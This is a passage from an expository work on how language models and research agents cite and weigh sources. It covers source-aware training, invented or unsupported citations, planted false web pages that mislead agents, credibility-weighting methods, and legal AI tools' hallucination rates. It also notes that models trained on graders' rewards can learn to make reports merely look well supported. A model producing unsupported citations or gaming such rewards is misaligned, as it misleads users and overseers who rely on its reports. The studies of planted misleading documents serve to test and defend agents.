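The experiments with random tags suggested that ordinary training leaves little record of where a model learned a claim. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to create that record in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They made 100,000 documents containing facts about invented people and gave each document an identifier made from pieces of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They first trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to predict the documents with the identifiers inserted. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents, with answers that ended in the right identifier, and tested it on questions about the other half.

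The identifier's position strongly affected whether the model could name the right document. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8 percent of the new questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3 percent of those answers. With random eight-digit identifiers, its first choice was right 39.8 percent of the time. Putting the identifier only once, at the start or end of the document, mostly failed, probably because the model linked it to the document as a whole and not to each fact. Repeating the identifier added about 80 percent more training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A single identifier at the end worked reasonably well, but only if the model recited the rest of the document before naming it.

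The software allowed the model to produce only identifiers that existed. It therefore couldn't invent a source, but a reader would have had no way of telling a wrong identifier from a right one. (Recalling real case citations from memory lacks even that safeguard.)

Each fact also appeared in only one original document, apart from reshuffled versions of it, so the experiment can't show which source a model would name for a claim that appears in a hundred documents. Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by giving identifiers only to reliable sources. That would help readers find good documents, but the model might then cite Harlan's opinion for something it had learned from a blog. A later project, *Cite Pretrain* (2025), added training text that linked documents and facts in both directions. This took 2.75 billion extra tokens for a corpus of 390 million.

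### When an agent cites web pages

A research agent is a system that searches the web repeatedly and writes a report with links. It avoids some of these problems because readers can open its sources. But a linked page may not exist, may not support the claim, or may support the claim without being the original document.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems, mostly from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. Between 5 and 18 percent of the links failed to open. To separate dead pages from invented ones, they looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. Between 3 and 13 percent of all links had no archived copy, so the pages had probably never existed. Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, but the method can also inflate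 them by counting real pages that the archive never saved as invented.

Broken links are fairly easy to fix. When the researchers gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a link-checking tool, the share of confirmed broken links in the models' final answers fell below 1 percent. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged.

A working link does not show that the source supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations that agents running Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1 gave for biomedical questions. Only about 0.7 percent of the identifiers were invented, but 15.9 percent of the real papers did not support the claim they were cited for. That figure may be too high because the grader, GLM-5.1, read only titles and abstracts. GLM-5.1 was also one of the models being tested.

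Models did worse on general research reports. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on questions that required many sources. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a relevant page. The share of cited claims that the page supported ranged from 39 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

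Some of these failures may come from the scoring. If a passage had one link at the end, the software applied that link to every uncited sentence before it, which the writer may not have intended. The grader also marked claims as wrong when it was unsure of them. Still, neither rule easily explains why the two models declined by such different amounts.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for the point at which errors enter. They studied three open-source systems in which several models pass work along. A searcher finds pages and extracts or summarises them, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The researchers compared each model's output with the material it had received and sorted the errors into four kinds:

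- the input doesn't support the statement;
- the statement relies on input that had no citation;
- the statement has lost its citation;
- the statement has some citations but lacks others it needs.

For each faulty sentence in the final report, they started with the orchestrator and worked backwards until they found a model that had made an error.

In NVIDIA's AI-Q system, 84.7 percent of the errors were traced to the orchestrator, and most of these involved missing or incomplete citations. The search for each error's source stopped at the first failure, so it didn't count researcher mistakes that led to orchestrator mistakes. When tested separately, AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8 percent of sampled sentences, compared with 30.9 percent for the orchestrator. Extracts from single pages were the most reliable material, with problems in 3.8 percent, while summaries that combined several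 pages had problems in 62 percent.

Hirsch and colleagues then gave the orchestrator those extracts in place of the researcher's notes. The share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information worked about as well. The test had only 50 questions and standard errors of three to four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

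None of these audits covers the models released in autumn 2026, which may do better. They also don't examine the third problem. A blog post that repeats the *Santa Clara* headnote would pass every test, because it exists, is relevant and fully supports the false claim. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) estimates that about 16 percent of the sources cited by four AI search engines on politics, health and the environment were AI-generated. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports experiments in which content posted on sites open to ordinary users appeared in AI answers, with citations.

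### Following a citation chain to its end

*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) advises people to open at least two primary sources behind any AI answer on health, money, law or civic matters. That is sensible for a question about the world, but the holding of a single case has only one primary source, and reaching it is often the hard part.

Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Gradients*, built a tool that helps with the first steps of tracing a claim. It separates first-degree evidence, which a cited paper provides itself, from second-degree evidence, which the paper takes from other sources. Readers can expand a second-degree passage to see extracts from the papers it cites. Fifteen students studied one claim with this tool and another with a program that answers questions about papers, then rewrote each claim from memory. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used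 gave the rewritten claims an average score of 4.00 with the new tool and 2.87 with the other. The study was small, and the new tool was less reliable at telling the two degrees of evidence apart than at telling support from contradiction.

An agent can extend the same idea until it reaches the original:

1. Write the claim as one checkable sentence and name the kind of document that would settle it.
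2. Open the cited page and copy the passage that supports the claim. If there isn't one, stop and mark the citation as unsupported.
3. Decide whether the passage is itself the original evidence or reports it from elsewhere. If it reports it, follow the reference and repeat step 2. Record each page's address, date and exact wording.
4. Read the relevant part of the original and compare it with the sentence from step 1.
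5. Look for a later correction, retraction or ruling that affects the original.

Suppose an agent's report says that the Supreme Court held in 1886 that corporations are persons, and links to a blog post. The post cites the 1978 *Bellotti* decision, which cites *Santa Clara*. In the official report of that case, Davis's headnote seems to confirm the claim. A careless agent would stop there, because the headnote is on the right page of the right volume. But the headnote is a summary, so under step 3 the agent goes on to read Harlan's opinion, which does not support the claim. An agent checking the claim that corporations are persons in American law today would go to later decisions instead, and those do support it.

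Comparing the original with the first wording matters because small changes add up. If one citation in six misstates its source and the errors are independent, a claim that passes through three citations has a 58 percent chance, (5/6)³, of staying accurate. The agent should also read one page at a time and keep the extracts, because AI-Q's combined summaries performed so badly.

Sometimes the agent can't read the original. A paywall or blocked request is not evidence that a page doesn't exist. Rao and colleagues' tool could not classify 10 to 20 percent of links, but when they opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89 percent led to pages that were live or blocked. The agent should look for a free legal copy, such as an author's manuscript or a court's own posting, and then ask whether the user has access. If neither works, it should not treat an abstract as a substitute for the original.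 It can cite the most direct account by someone who read the original, and should make clear that it hasn't read the original itself.

If the original is missing, the agent should try a web archive and then search by title, author or case number. It can cite an archived copy with its date. If the agent finds no trace of the document, the reference may be invented, and the agent should drop any claim that depends on it alone. Historical documents are an exception, because a genuine letter may survive only as a quotation in a biography. The agent should then cite the biography and say that the letter is lost.

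If the original is in another language, the agent should find the passage and translate it before looking at any published translation, so that it isn't influenced by a mistake in that translation. It can then compare how the two translations handle the words the claim depends on, such as "may" and "must". With laws, it also needs to check which language versions are binding. If it can find only a translation, it should name the translation as its source.

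A chain may also return to a page the agent has already visited, or end at a page that cites no source. The agent should then report that it found no original, though searching for an odd detail, like the misread $800 a mile, may still reveal where the claim began. A limit of perhaps ten pages per chain keeps the agent from searching too long.

The record from step 3 also shows when several citation chains lead to the same document. If ten pages all lead back to Davis's headnote, they count as one source. If two chains end at originals that disagree, following citations won't resolve the conflict, and the model has to choose between them.

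## Making a model weigh conflicting documents when it answers

When retrieved documents disagree, the ideal reader described earlier would weight each one by its source's track record and count copies only once. Researchers test how close models come to this by planting false documents among true ones and recording which the model follows.

### Source preferences and repetition

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open models from 2024 and 2025, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each question was about an invented person, building, event or similar subject. The model received two tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and had to choose between the two versions. Both were equally plausible, and using tables removed differences in writing style. The researchers asked each question with and without named sources and calculated

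preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources).

Suppose two tables give conflicting birth dates, and a model assigns one date a probability of 50 percent when neither table names a source. If that probability rises to 62 percent when the table with that date is attributed to a government registry and the other to a social media user, the model prefers the registry by 12 percentage points. Subtracting the original probability removes any preference for the date itself. The team also repeated every question with the tables in the opposite order, because many models favor a table based on its position.

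All the sources were invented, so no model could know their track records. Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users, and the overall ranking put government first. Models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. These preferences are a sensible default for rumors, but they don't account for how close a source is to the original. For example, they would rank the IRS's simplified publications very highly because a government agency publishes them.

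When the researchers asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the models' answers mostly matched their behavior and showed stronger preferences. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model named one source as more credible and relied more on the other. Most models rarely chose "Can't be answered" when it was available, although they had little basis for choosing between two equally plausible tables.

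Repeating the less credible version overturned the ranking. The team set one government table against social media support in three arrangements and measured how much the average preference changed.

| Support for the social media version | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 |

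The first two arrangements contain the same evidence, and the third contains only one user's claim. The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared, not to how many sources supported it. Telling them to assess credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers kept one copy of Gemma 3 4B unchanged as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", to minimise

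0.2 × D(teacher, student; no repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term preserves the model's original preferences. The second trains the student to treat a repeated table as the teacher treats a single one. Training used 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and named individuals, while the test used government agencies and social media users.

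When an unattributed table was repeated against a government one, this training and a prompt about credibility together cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government source. Against social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

The training carried over to new kinds of source, which is encouraging. But every repeated table was an exact copy, which ordinary software could have removed, whereas most errors are reworded as they spread. The test also included no independent sources that agreed, so a developer who used this method would need to check that the model still gives such agreement proper weight.

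### Naming the better source and copying the worse one

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, examined whether models act on what they know about sources. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. Each document came with a web address, and the prompt told the model to disregard untrustworthy sources. There were three tasks:

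- *Ignoring a dubious source.* Only an unreliable document answers the question, and the model should reply that it doesn't know.
- *Resolving a contradiction.* A reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different numbers, and the model should give the reliable one.
- *Filtering a summary.* Each document contains a fact that the other lacks, and the model should leave out the unreliable one.

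The table gives the error rates in percent when the unreliable source was fan fiction. In the last two tasks, the reliable source was the encyclopedia.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a dubious source | 99.8 | 71.3 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| Resolving a contradiction | 24.3 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Filtering a summary | 29.5 | 6.7 | 33.5 | 48.7 |

When the encyclopedia and the fan fiction disagreed, OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose the encyclopedia, yet it put the fan fiction's facts into about half of its summaries. One reason may be that the model only has to rank the sources when they contradict each other, so even a slight preference for the encyclopedia is enough. In the other tasks, nothing contradicts the fan fiction, so the model needs a minimum standard for using a source at all.

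A claim can also lose its source while the model is working. In one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote that fan fiction is creative writing and that it should use the document with caution. Its draft then mentioned that the agency might run grants for local resilience projects, which only the fan fiction had suggested. The final version named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program". By then the claim was part of Gemini's own draft, with no label showing its source. The lost citations in the multi-model research systems described earlier are a similar failure.

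The test scores don't show how cautious some of the errors were. Ahdritz and Kleiman also paired 413 real Reuters articles with articles from unreliable sites and inserted a contradictory detail, such as the color of Colin Powell's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 24 percent of these questions, but it answered "I don't know" to 22 percent, so it apparently seldom copied the wrong detail. When asked to explain, it typically said that the documents conflicted and that the Reuters article was more trustworthy, but it didn't use that information to choose an answer.

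Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The model read a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated the same quantity, then gave its own estimate. The researchers measured its reliance on one source as

(model's estimate − average of the others) / (source's estimate − average of the others),

so 0 means that the model followed the others and 1 that it followed the source.

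In one version, an analyst who disagreed with everyone else reported a survey of 2,400 customers with a 95 percent interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, when the correct width would be about 4 points. All six models identified this flaw at least 95 percent of the time when asked to review the claim by itself. Within the conversation, the three Claude models questioned it in only 15 to 29 percent of cases, and even then they endorsed the analyst about half to three-quarters of the time. The analyst had said 49 percent and the others about 82. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but then estimated 52 to 55 percent, so its reliance on the analyst was about 0.86.

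Averaged over three subjects, impossible statistics added about 74 percent as much influence as valid ones. But the models' ability to spot impossible statistics varied, and in the marketing example they rarely caught an impossible p-value even in isolation.

A general instruction to evaluate sources critically hardly helped. A checklist naming the exact flaws lowered GPT-5.4's reliance on the impossible statistics from 0.48 to 0.26, and its reliance on valid ones from 0.58 to 0.54. Claude Opus 4.5's reliance fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for the impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for the valid ones. Pradhan and Goley describe the effect of prompting as blanket scepticism, which seems too harsh for these two models, since both discounted the impossible statistics more than the valid ones. But nobody writing a prompt for ordinary use would know the flaws in advance, and the checklist made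 some of the weaker models rely more on the impossible statistics.

### One false page among thousands

In these tests the researchers chose which documents the model saw, but a search agent can look for more evidence and may discover that a page is wrong. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four invented webs with 15,476 articles on 77 sites and asked agents 587 questions about them, ten times each. Agents could search and read freely for up to 100 rounds. Shah and Ozgur warned them in the prompt that some articles might contain fabrications and told them to compare sources where possible.

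In half of the runs, the researchers placed one false article at the top of the first search results. One question asked for the maximum fine per violation under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article said it was $8.7 million, cited a made-up study and called the correct figure a common mistake. In a typical failure, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90 percent confidence.

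| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The agents barely searched more when the evidence conflicted. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page reads per question without the false article and 6.61 with it. In some runs, it read five or six articles, including correct ones, and still gave the false figure.

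People using the same search tool got 98 percent right without the false article and 93 percent with it, so the questions were answerable. But the comparison somewhat favors people. It covered only 50 questions from one of the four webs, and people answered each question under both conditions, so some may have remembered the answer from the first time.

Shah and Ozgur suspect that the agents rely too heavily on the first result, but they did not test the false article lower in the results. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both positions with agents that write long reports. Misleading documents anywhere in the results could apparently mislead these agents. They adopted a false conclusion in 66.2 percent of reports when the misleading documents were near the top and in 64.5 percent when they were near the bottom.

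How directly a document states an answer may matter more than its rank. *DRNoise* (2026) presents 100 tasks in which no true document states the answer. In one task, the agent must find which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records, such as certificate lists and delivery logs, lead to the same company. *DRNoise* then adds one ordinary-looking article that names a different supplier outright.

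| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

The *Santa Clara* headnote is likewise far more direct than Harlan's opinion.

*DRNoise* also includes a simple model of why a capable agent fails. Suppose an agent always finds the answer when there is no false article, and always rejects a false article once it has seen enough evidence against it. Finding that evidence takes m steps, and at each step there is a probability s that the agent stops and accepts the false answer. It is then deceived with probability

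1 − (1 − s)ᵐ.

If s is 0.2 and m is 5, the formula gives 67 percent. Allowing more searches doesn't help, because the agent stops before it uses them. The formula leaves out agents that find the contrary evidence and ignore it, which also happened in the tests. The agent's software also matters, since GPT-5.4 lost 48 points instead of 66 in a different research framework.

*DRNoise* and the study by Zhu and colleagues, both from July 2026, come closest to retesting *Synthetic Web* on newer models. Zhu and colleagues tested Gemini Deep Research and two open frameworks running DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. Adding one misleading document raised the share of reports that adopted its false conclusion from 0 to 54.7 percent on average. The models behind the open frameworks had all classified these documents as misleading when asked to check them individually. This agreement is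 partly due to how the documents were selected, because the researchers kept only those that five models had all flagged. There appears to be no comparable test of models released since July, so the current rates are unknown.

### Voting by estimated reliability

One remedy is to do the weighing outside the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called RA-RAG, which has the model answer the question once for each source, using only that source's documents. The system replaces answers that the documents don't support with "I don't know" and groups answers that mean the same thing. It then adds up the weights of the sources behind each group and picks the answer with the highest total.

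RA-RAG estimates the sources' weights without an answer key, using a simplified form of the truth-discovery methods described earlier. It starts with equal weights and chooses answers to a set of test questions by weighted vote. It then scores each source against those answers, updates the weights, and repeats the process. A source's estimated reliability, w, is the share of its answers that match the chosen ones, not counting "I don't know". With N sources, its new weight is Nw − 1.

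In one example, the question was when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* began. Of six sources, three had no answer, two gave November 2018 and one gave November 2017, which was correct. A simple majority vote would have chosen 2018. The two wrong sources had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, so their weights were 0.56 and 0.92, a total of 1.48. The correct source had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so the weighted vote chose 2017.

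Querying every source requires processing a lot of text, so RA-RAG queries sources from most to least reliable and stops after finding four with relevant information. With 1,000 simulated sources and GPT-4o-mini, this reduced the text processed by 99 percent and lowered accuracy only from 78.0 to 76.8 percent.

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a social media account by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 from fact-checkers' verdicts. These are good results, but news searches on politicians' claims may well have returned the fact-checks themselves. The researchers acknowledge that specialised topics are harder because there is less to check against.

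Counting by source solves part of the repetition problem, since a blog that repeats a claim fifty times still gets one vote. It doesn't help when fifty blogs copy one headnote, because RA-RAG, like Knowledge-Based Trust, then rates the copiers as more reliable because they agree. A developer would need to group copied sources first, or choose test questions whose answers someone has checked against the originals.

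*CrEst*, a method for scoring the credibility of individual documents, rewards agreement even more directly. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, use software that turns each document into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They assume that a perfectly accurate document would lie somewhere among the retrieved ones, and estimate how far each document is from it. If d(i, j) is the average squared distance between documents i and j, then document i's squared distance from the truth is

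½ × [d(i, j) + d(i, k) − d(j, k)],

and its credibility is 1 divided by that number. (The paper prints the formula without the brackets, but its derivation requires them.)

Suppose the distances are 3 between documents 1 and 2, 7 between 1 and 3, and 8 between 2 and 3. Document 1's estimated distance from the truth is then (3 + 7 − 8)/2, or 1. The same formula gives 2 for document 2 and 6 for document 3, so document 1 is the most credible. Now suppose document 1 is Harlan's opinion and documents 2 and 3 are copies of one false summary. The copies are 0 apart and, say, 4 from the opinion. The opinion's estimated distance from the truth is (4 + 4 − 0)/2, or 4, while each copy's is (4 + 0 − 4)/2, or 0, so the formula gives the copies infinite credibility.

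Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half of the retrieved documents are unreliable, but they consider this rare. It may be rare in searches generally, but not when the popular account is wrong.

CrEst can put its scores in the prompt, as low, medium or high credibility, or use them to adjust how strongly the model attends to each document. Putting the scores in the prompt raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 59.7 to 64.3 percent on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, but lowered Gemma 7B's from 26.6 to 22.6 percent on another question set. All the models tested were small and older. Embeddings reflect subject and wording as well as claims, so two accounts of *Santa Clara* that differ only on the holding could have very similar embeddings.

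### Pointing out the conflict

A developer can also leave the decision to the model but tell it where the documents disagree. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, split an answer into single claims and have a model mark whether each document supports, contradicts or doesn't address each one. The first of their two scores is the share of claims that have both support and contradiction. The second is the average, over all claims, of

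contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents).

If nine pages support a claim and one contradicts it, the claim scores 0.1. The score measures the balance of documents, so a false claim also scores 0.1 if nine copied pages support it and one page contradicts it.

The researchers tested this as feedback on TruthfulQA's misconception questions. Each model answered from ten Google results, received a report of the conflicts in its answer and answered again. Accuracy rose from 82.60 to 85.03 percent for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 84.85 to 88.96 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An ordinary instruction to weigh the evidence helped less.

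They also asked gpt-oss-20b to judge how trustworthy each document was before answering again. Its score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19, about one more correct answer in 600 questions. A gain that small could easily be due to chance. The result also fits the tests above, in which models could often judge sources well but then failed to use those judgements.

Pointing out a conflict to a model can make its answer worse when most of the pages are wrong. One model was asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore and correctly answered that only importing and selling it are. After the conflict was pointed out, the model changed its answer because several official-looking pages said that chewing it was illegal too. Liu and colleagues cite this as a sign that the model still has difficulty judging which conflicting sources are reliable.

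### Training on credibility

The fine-tuning that reduced repetition bias taught a model to disregard one misleading cue, but not which source to believe. According to Adila and colleagues, Pan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on documents that people had marked for credibility, so that a model can learn to use the marks when it writes. Hwang and colleagues object that such marks reflect a source's reputation, which may differ from its reliability and doesn't exist for obscure sources. Under this approach, the official report of *Santa Clara*, including its headnote, would get the highest mark.

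Developers could also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The tasks in *DRNoise* would suit this because the correct answer is known and follows from the records. But if every training task had complete records and a false summary, the model could earn full reward by ignoring all summaries. It would then do badly when a sound review article was the only document available. Developers should therefore include tasks in which the summary is correct and the records are missing, and others in which several summaries agree because their writers checked the facts.

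What the reward measures also matters. Pradhan and Goley found that, in the cases they examined, post-training strengthened models' preference for sources with a technical-sounding method and did not teach them to check the numbers. If graders reward reports that look well supported, a model can learn to make its reports look that way even when they aren't. A reward that depends on whether the cited passage supports the claim is harder to satisfy that way.

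### Fetching the original before answering

When a question concerns one ruling or study, it is better to open the original than to weigh accounts of it, but an agent may not do so even when it has the tools. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses, 18 times each. The agent running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra opened official documents and searched within them, and 94 percent of its citations went to nine documents, mostly company filings. The agent running Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 had a tool for opening pages but never used it. It wrote its reports from search results and cited 35 sources per report, while the other agent cited 7.

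This was a single task, and the agents had different search tools and settings, so the difference may not come from the models. The researchers also didn't check which reports were more accurate. But the result suggests that a long list of citations is weak evidence that an agent has read any original sources.

The simplest rule is an instruction to treat retrieved claims as unverified and to support important ones with primary sources or independent reliable evidence. When Zhu and colleagues gave their agents this instruction, fewer reports adopted the false conclusion, but some still did. The software around the model can enforce a stricter rule by rejecting an answer until its log shows that the agent has opened the original source behind each decisive claim. Shah and Ozgur point out that software can enforce a procedure in a way that training people to follow a checklist cannot.

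Agents in both *Synthetic Web* and *DRNoise* sometimes had the correct evidence and still followed the false page, so opening the original source isn't enough. Comparing a claim with the original should be a separate step in which a model sees only the claim and the relevant passage. Models do better at checking one thing at a time, but the question has to be narrow. When Pradhan and Goley asked models to review statistical claims in isolation, the models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so a filter based on "Is this source credible?" could discard most of the good documents. "Does this passage support this sentence?" is easier to answer and audit.

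The check should also come late. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a misleading document led to a false conclusion in 40.5 percent of reports when it was present from the start and in 44.2 percent when it appeared midway. It did much more harm when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Adding a second agent to check the finished report claim by claim helped but did not solve the problem. That agent ran on the same model and searched the same collection, which still contained the misleading document. A checker that could read only the originals would avoid this weakness.

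### An order of operations

A system that combines these methods could work in the following order. Each step has a sign that shows when it has failed.

1. Group the retrieved pages by source, and merge pages that copy one another. If adding a second copy of a page changes the answer, the grouping has failed.
2. Open the original behind each claim that could decide the answer. If the log shows only searches, or the citations lead only to descriptions of the original, the agent has skipped this step.
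3. Compare each claim with the original's own words in a separate call. If the model's notes call a source unreliable but its answer contains a fact found only there, the comparison had no effect.
4. If no original is available, or the originals themselves conflict, weigh the independent groups by their measured reliability. If a source's score rises when other sites copy it, the weights are measuring popularity.
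5. Write the answer and report any conflict that remains. If the model answers "I don't know" while explaining that one source is clearly better, it is too cautious. If it gives one figure and never mentions a credible source that disagrees, it is too confident.
6. Check the finished draft again, sentence by sentence. A sentence with no supporting passage probably entered during drafting.

A developer can test the whole sequence by adding to the search results one well-written page that directly states a falsehood. If the agent changes its answer but runs no more searches than before, it accepted the page without checking it.

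## Applying the order of legal authority

When legal sources conflict, lawyers can often apply a rule instead of estimating which source is more reliable. A ruling by the highest court prevails over a lower court's, no matter how well the lower court argued or how many websites repeat its view. A model that answers legal questions therefore has to account for which texts outrank others and whether each is still in force.

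### Six checks on one question

Take the question "When does the undue burden standard apply in abortion cases?" The standard comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 decision in which the US Supreme Court let states regulate abortion before a fetus could survive outside the womb, provided the rules did not place an undue burden on women seeking one. Textbooks, news stories and exam answers repeated this for thirty years. Suppose a search returns a clearly written student guide from 2019 that does the same. A lawyer would check it in this order:

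1. *Jurisdiction.* The lawyer first asks whose law governs. This question concerns the US Constitution, which applies in every state. A state's own constitution may protect abortion more strongly, so whether a particular state can ban it is a separate question.
2. *Type of text.* A constitution outranks a statute, and a statute outranks a regulation. Courts decide what all three mean, so their opinions have legal force too. A student guide has none, and neither does a headnote like the one in *Santa Clara*. The Constitution doesn't mention abortion, so the lawyer needs a court opinion.
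3. *Level of court.* A decision binds the courts below in the same system, while judges elsewhere may follow it if it persuades them. On the US Constitution, the Supreme Court outranks every other court, state or federal.
4. *Holding or passing remark.* The holding is the court's ruling on a point it had to decide. Its other comments, called dicta, bind nobody. Nor do dissents, or the parties' arguments, which judges often summarise at length before rejecting them. Only three justices joined the part of *Casey* that set out the standard, but later majorities used it to decide cases, so the guide has not mistaken a remark for a ruling.
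5. *Date.* The guide dates from 2019 and *Casey* from 1992. The lawyer looks for anything newer from the same court and finds *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, from 2022.
6. *Later treatment.* A later court can overrule a decision, which ends its force as precedent. It can also distinguish the decision, which leaves it in force but finds that it doesn't fit the new facts. A legislature can amend a statute and make older rulings on it obsolete. In *Dobbs*, the Court overruled *Casey*. Courts now ask only whether the legislature had a rational basis for an abortion law, a test that states pass much more easily.

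So the standard no longer applies under the federal Constitution. The guide was right when its author wrote it, but its text contains no sign, for a reader or a model, that it is now wrong.

Ordinary software can handle several of these checks if a database records each document's type, court, place and date. It usually takes careful reading to tell whether a passage states a holding, or how a later court treated an earlier case.

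In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, a question about this standard. The tool answered with the *Casey* rule and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. *Reynolds* is a real case that no court had overturned, so it carried a positive symbol from the company's *citator*, a service that marks whether a case is still good law. But the tool had relied on a passage in *Reynolds* that describes *Casey*, which had been overruled. A citator rates only the linked case, so its symbol doesn't show whether a passage taken from that case describes another case that has been overruled.

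### What the commercial tools got wrong

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) found that general-purpose chatbots gave false answers to between 58 and 82 percent of legal questions on average. Those models are long out of date, and the study didn't cover the tools that legal publishers had begun to introduce in late 2023, which search for real documents before answering. One such publisher, LexisNexis, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

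Magesh and colleagues tested such claims with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly before the main test, so they couldn't later pick the ones the tools got wrong. The set had 80 general research questions, 70 about particular places or changes in the law, 30 about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 built on a false premise. They graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. This includes misreadings of real cases as well as inventions.

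| Tool | Tested in 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | March 22–April 22 | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | May 23–27 | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | March 22–April 22 | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 Turbo, answering without documents, hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools. Most of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete, meaning that it refused, missed the point or cited nothing, so its overall hallucination rate appears as low as Lexis+ AI's. When incomplete answers are excluded, about 21 percent of Lexis+ AI's answers contained a hallucination, compared with about 45 percent for each of the other two tools.

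Many of the errors correspond to a failed check. Westlaw's tool got several holdings backwards. In *Doo v. Packwood*, a trial court had refused to enforce a ban on running a grocery store in a building, and the appeals court reversed that ruling. The tool reported the trial court's view as the result. An appeals court has to describe the decision under review, so it often clearly states the answer it goes on to reject.

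The tools also attributed parties' statements and arguments to the court. In a case about the online game Second Life, the judge noted that the company behind it had announced it would recognise users' intellectual property. Westlaw's tool attributed that recognition to the court. In another case, a defendant argued that a federal sentencing law was unconstitutional and the appeals court disagreed, but the tool reported that the court had recognised the law as unconstitutional.

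Some answers got the hierarchy of courts wrong. Westlaw's tool produced the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. The Nebraska court hadn't cited the case. Lexis+ AI gave a California rule that let police search a car for a driver's identification, but the case it cited as support had overruled that rule.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case with a red flag in Westlaw's citator. If so, a safeguard against bad citations removed the citation that would have let a lawyer catch the error.

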